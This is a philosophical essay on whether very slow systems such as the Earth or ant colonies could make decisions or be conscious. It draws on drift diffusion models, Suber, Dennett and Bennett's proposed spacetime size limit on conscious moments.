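If the Earth does make decisions, each one might take 100,000 years, and many people would feel that nothing so slow could be a mind. That feeling may be no better founded than the preference for minds whose parts are physically joined. There are good arguments that a mind can be slow, but there are also two arguments that slowness can be a problem: a conscious moment has to be unified, and an answer is useless if it comes after the question has changed.

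### The same choice at a slower speed

The drift diffusion model gives the simplest reason to think that speed does not matter. Its error rate depends on the threshold z, the drift A and the noise c only through the ratio Az/c². Multiplying A and c² by the same factor therefore changes the mean decision time, (z/A) tanh(Az/c²), but not the error rate.

With A and c both at 1 and z at 2, the system is wrong 1.8 per cent of the time and takes 1.93 units of time on average to decide. If the unit is a second, a system running at a millionth of the speed would take 22 days on average, and one running at a billionth of the speed would take 61 years. Both would still be wrong 1.8 per cent of the time.

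A system can decide more slowly without becoming less accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and someone tosses it until one side leads by six. At one toss a second, the decision takes about 25 seconds and is wrong 8 per cent of the time. At one toss a year, it takes about 25 years and is wrong just as often, because each toss is as informative as before. Running at half speed halves both A, the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and c², the variance of the noise per unit time, so a decision of the same accuracy takes twice as long. A harder problem that halves A alone quadruples the time.

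Functionalists have a similar reason to disregard speed when they think about pain or belief. A machine table lists what each input leads to, but not how long each step takes. A Coke machine whose gears took a week to turn would still have the same two states. A functionalist could add times to the table, but would then have to explain why a state that did the same job more slowly was not a pain.

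The rescaling argument is about choosing, so it supports the claim that a very slow system could be an agent, or a mind in the loose sense. It leaves open whether such a system would feel anything.

### Gaps that nobody notices

The American philosopher Peter Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, asks how slowly consciousness could run. He imagines copying every signal in a brain by carrying pennies from one pail to another, with the pails perhaps light years apart. In case the pails leave out something essential, he also imagines an ordinary brain with a knob that slows its electricity and chemistry. Turning the knob down might make the mind stop suddenly at some point, fade gradually, or do neither.

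Suber's best puzzle is why we never notice the short time a signal takes to get from one neuron to the next. If the mind consists of the signals, nobody is there to notice the pauses between them, and longer pauses would be no more noticeable than short ones. Explaining the puzzle by saying that the pauses are tiny, and that billions of other neurons are busy during each one, treats the mind as a spectator watching its own neurons. Suber added in 2000 that a mind with slower signals could be "just as sharp, only slower".

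He suggests an experiment on an intelligent machine. Researchers would switch it off for longer and longer periods, and each time they switched it back on, they would ask it whether it had noticed anything unusual. If it always restarted in exactly the state in which it stopped, it would have nothing to notice. People, by contrast, know they have been asleep because they wake up in a different state.

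The argument answers the objection that a slow mind would have a jerky experience, but it does not show that a slow mind would have any experience. If consciousness stopped when the knob reached a certain point, nobody would notice the gaps then either. As long as everything reaching the slowed brain slowed down too, the brain would still go through the same states in the same order and would still say that it was conscious. A functionalist will take this as good evidence that it is conscious, but someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the physics of neurons need not.

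Suber recognizes that some properties do depend on speed. Cooling a balloon slows the air molecules inside it, and the balloon shrinks. But it shrinks mainly because the air outside still presses as hard as before, so the shrinking depends on how fast the molecules inside move compared with those outside.

Slow consciousness is hard to imagine, but this may reflect the limits of our imagination more than the nature of consciousness. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James reported a calculation by the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer about creatures that perceive events at other speeds. We can note about ten events in a second. A creature that noted 10,000, and had as many impressions in its life as we have in ours, would live less than a month and never experience a change of seasons. By the same calculation, a creature that noted one event every 100 seconds would have as many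 impressions in a year as we have in about nine hours.

### A limit on size

Suber also recalls hearing Hofstadter say that a neuron can reach neurons in another person's brain, through speech and behaviour, but far more slowly than it reaches neurons in its own brain. Perhaps speed is all that separates one self from another. If so, a mind cannot grow indefinitely, because signals take longer to cross a larger system.

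Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University (not the Jonathan Bennett who proposed the unity condition) turns this thought into a formula in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026). He makes two assumptions about a conscious moment, such as seeing a tomato as red, round and within reach. The first is that all the ingredients must be present together at some instant. His paper *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* proves that a system can produce every ingredient during a period without ever having them all at once, just as a pianist can play the notes of a chord one after another. The second assumption is that the places holding the ingredients must exchange signals in both directions before the moment ends.

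Let v be the speed of the signals and θ the length of the moment. A signal has to go out and an answer has to come back within θ, so two places in direct contact can be at most vθ/2 apart. If every place must be in direct contact with every other, that is also the largest possible size of the system. If each place exchanges signals only with a central hub, two links end to end can span vθ. The diameter D therefore satisfies

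D ≤ κvθ

where κ is 1 with a hub and ½ without one. With signals at 10 metres a second and moments of 20 thousandths of a second, the limit is 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 without. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so it needs either a hub or a slightly longer moment.

Turned round, the formula gives the shortest moment that a system of a given size could have:

θ ≥ D/(κv)

| System | What carries the signal | With a hub | Without a hub |
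|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 15 cm across | Nerve fibres, 10 metres a second | 0.015 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Ant nest, 50 cm across | Ants walking 2 cm a second | 25 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Ant colony, 10 metres across | Ants walking 1 cm a second | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| The Earth | Light in optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| The Earth | Air carrying carbon dioxide | About a year | About two years |

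Experiments on perception suggest that people combine what they sense over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If a colony's moment lasted 50 milliseconds and its ants walked 2 centimetres a second, the colony could be no more than a millimetre across. Bennett therefore thinks the limit may rule out this kind of consciousness in ant colonies. He accepts that colonies solve problems through slow contacts between their members, so his argument is only about consciousness. People in conversation face the same difficulty, because a turn takes from a fraction of a second to several seconds. Bennett similarly concludes that joining a person's mind to an AI system through too slow a connection would produce "a bigger committee" and not a bigger mind.

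The evidence for the two assumptions comes from brains. When people consciously see a briefly shown image, distant areas of the cortex synchronize for a moment. When they miss it, activity within each area can be much the same, but the areas synchronize less. Bennett accepts that this does not prove his first assumption, but says that without it almost anything, even a rock, could count as conscious over a long enough period. But his theory already excludes rocks, because it requires a conscious system to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events. The assumptions may well describe human consciousness, but nobody knows whether they hold for every possible kind.

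### Whether a moment could last a minute

One reply is that θ need not have the human value, and Suber's knob strongly supports it. If the knob slows a brain a thousandfold, the brain's signals travel at 1 centimetre a second, about the speed of a walking ant. Its moments last 20 seconds instead of 20 milliseconds, so vθ is still 20 centimetres and the slowed brain meets the limit as well as the ordinary one does. The formula limits a system's size relative to the length of its moments, but it does not rule out a system for being slow.

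Measurements of brains suggest that the shortest possible moment varies among primates. Bennett reanalysed published measurements of the fibres that join the two halves of the brain in 15 primates. The heaviest brain weighed 148 times as much as the lightest, and its signals took about three times as long to cross between the halves. If a moment has to include both halves, larger brains need longer moments unless they are organised differently.

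In the version of *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026) that he posted two weeks after the first, he answers that θ cannot be chosen freely, because some physical process has to set it. The ingredients of a moment also usually have to last as long as the moment does. A pattern of activity in the cortex lasts only 10 to 100 milliseconds. If a colony's ingredients were patterns like these inside the heads of its ants, they would vanish long before any ant could cross the nest.

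However, the colony might have slower ingredients, such as the strength of its scent trails or the share of its ants doing each task. These can last for hours. If they last about 10,000 seconds and ants walk at 1 centimetre a second, the size limit with a hub is 100 metres, so a colony 10 metres across is well within it. Bennett concedes this, though the summary of the same version still lists ant colonies as ruled out.

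He has two remaining doubts about the colony. The first is that statistical facts about a colony may not belong to a single instant the way a pattern of firing neurons does. But each nest site has a definite number of ants at any instant, and his definition allows an ingredient to be any physical condition that either holds or does not. The second doubt is that too little may happen at once. That is a serious problem for another of his examples, a computer that works through its steps in turn, but thousands of ants work at the same time. He also proves that when each ingredient lasts until the end of the moment, producing them one after another is enough to bring them all together, like a pianist who keeps every key held down. Slow, lasting ingredients therefore make his first assumption easier to meet.

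The limit is also looser than the two values of κ suggest. κ is half the number of links between the two most distant parts of the network. If ants at opposite ends of a nest needed only a chain of ten links between them, with each ant in contact with its neighbours, κ would be 5 and the shortest moment for the half-metre nest would be 5 seconds. The limit also depends on the signal. Carpenter ants drum on the walls of their nests to raise the alarm, and the vibration crosses half a metre of wood in a few milliseconds at most. An alarm carries very little information, but the formula does not include the amount of information a signal carries.

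So the limit allows colonies with moments of half a minute or more, but not colonies with moments as short as ours. Fifty seconds may not be long for a colony. The acorn ants that Chan and colleagues studied took about 68 minutes on average to complete a move, which is enough time for roughly 80 to 160 moments of 25 to 50 seconds. A person has that many 50-millisecond moments in four to eight seconds.

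*The New Tractatus Program* (2026), a more speculative theory of consciousness, also proposes that the length of a moment depends on the system. It adds that very slow integration may fail to produce the unified present that ordinary conscious access needs, but does not give a threshold.

### Answers that come too late

The person who tosses a coin once a year relies on the coin staying the same for 25 years. Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed matters to intelligence because real surroundings do change. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could be a hundred times slower and lose nothing, but the same creature would be "worse than moronic" in our universe.

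Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, work out how change limits an observer's accuracy. Suppose somebody secretly swaps the coin for its opposite from time to time. The best observer gives old tosses less weight, because they may have come from the other coin, so the observer's confidence stops growing however long the tossing goes on. The best observer's accuracy depends only on the average amount of information gained between changes.

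By their formula, an observer who gets about 250 tosses between swaps can correctly identify the coin in use at most about 96 per cent of the time. With 25 tosses between swaps, the limit is about 81 per cent. With two or three, it is about 60 per cent, which is no better than going by the latest toss. If an observer slows down tenfold while the swaps continue at the old rate, its limit falls from 96 per cent to 81. If the swaps slow down tenfold as well, the observer loses nothing, as Dennett says.

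An observer can also wait for strong evidence before answering. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues show that this can make the answers as accurate as desired, but the wait becomes extremely long when little information arrives between changes, and even a correct answer goes out of date at the next change.

According to the review *Collective decision-making in microbes*, bee and ant colonies that need a new home urgently, for example because bad weather is coming, decide faster and less accurately. In the drift diffusion model, this amounts to lowering the evidence threshold for a decision.

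The parts of a large system can also handle urgent matters. Sandberg points out that people react quickly although the brain as a whole is slow, because fast lower levels handle most tasks and slower higher levels step in when needed. He suggests that much larger minds could have more such levels, with the highest ones very slow. An ant colony works somewhat like this, since a single ant can dodge a threat at once while the colony takes an hour or more to move to a new nest.

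Whether rock weathering responds in time depends on the disturbance. It is far too slow for industrial warming, and too slow for the orbital changes that pace the ice ages over tens of thousands of years. But it is quick compared with the brightening of the Sun, which takes hundreds of millions of years, so if weathering were a response to anything, it would be to that brightening.

To be an agent, a system must respond in time, because an agent acts on its picture of its surroundings and cannot guide its actions by a picture that is always out of date. This requirement does not settle whether the system feels anything. Suber distinguishes the external speed a creature needs to survive in a changing world from an internal speed that may or may not be needed for any experience at all. He reads Dennett as arguing for the first requirement without ruling out the second. The size limit proposed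 in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* concerns internal speed.

How quickly a system exchanges signals does not determine whether it responds in time. People linked by optical fibre could exchange signals across the Earth within a tenth to a fifth of a second, so distance is no great obstacle to a conscious planet, yet their governments may still respond to carbon dioxide too late. An ant colony usually finds a new home in time, though if it is conscious at all, one of its moments may last most of a minute.
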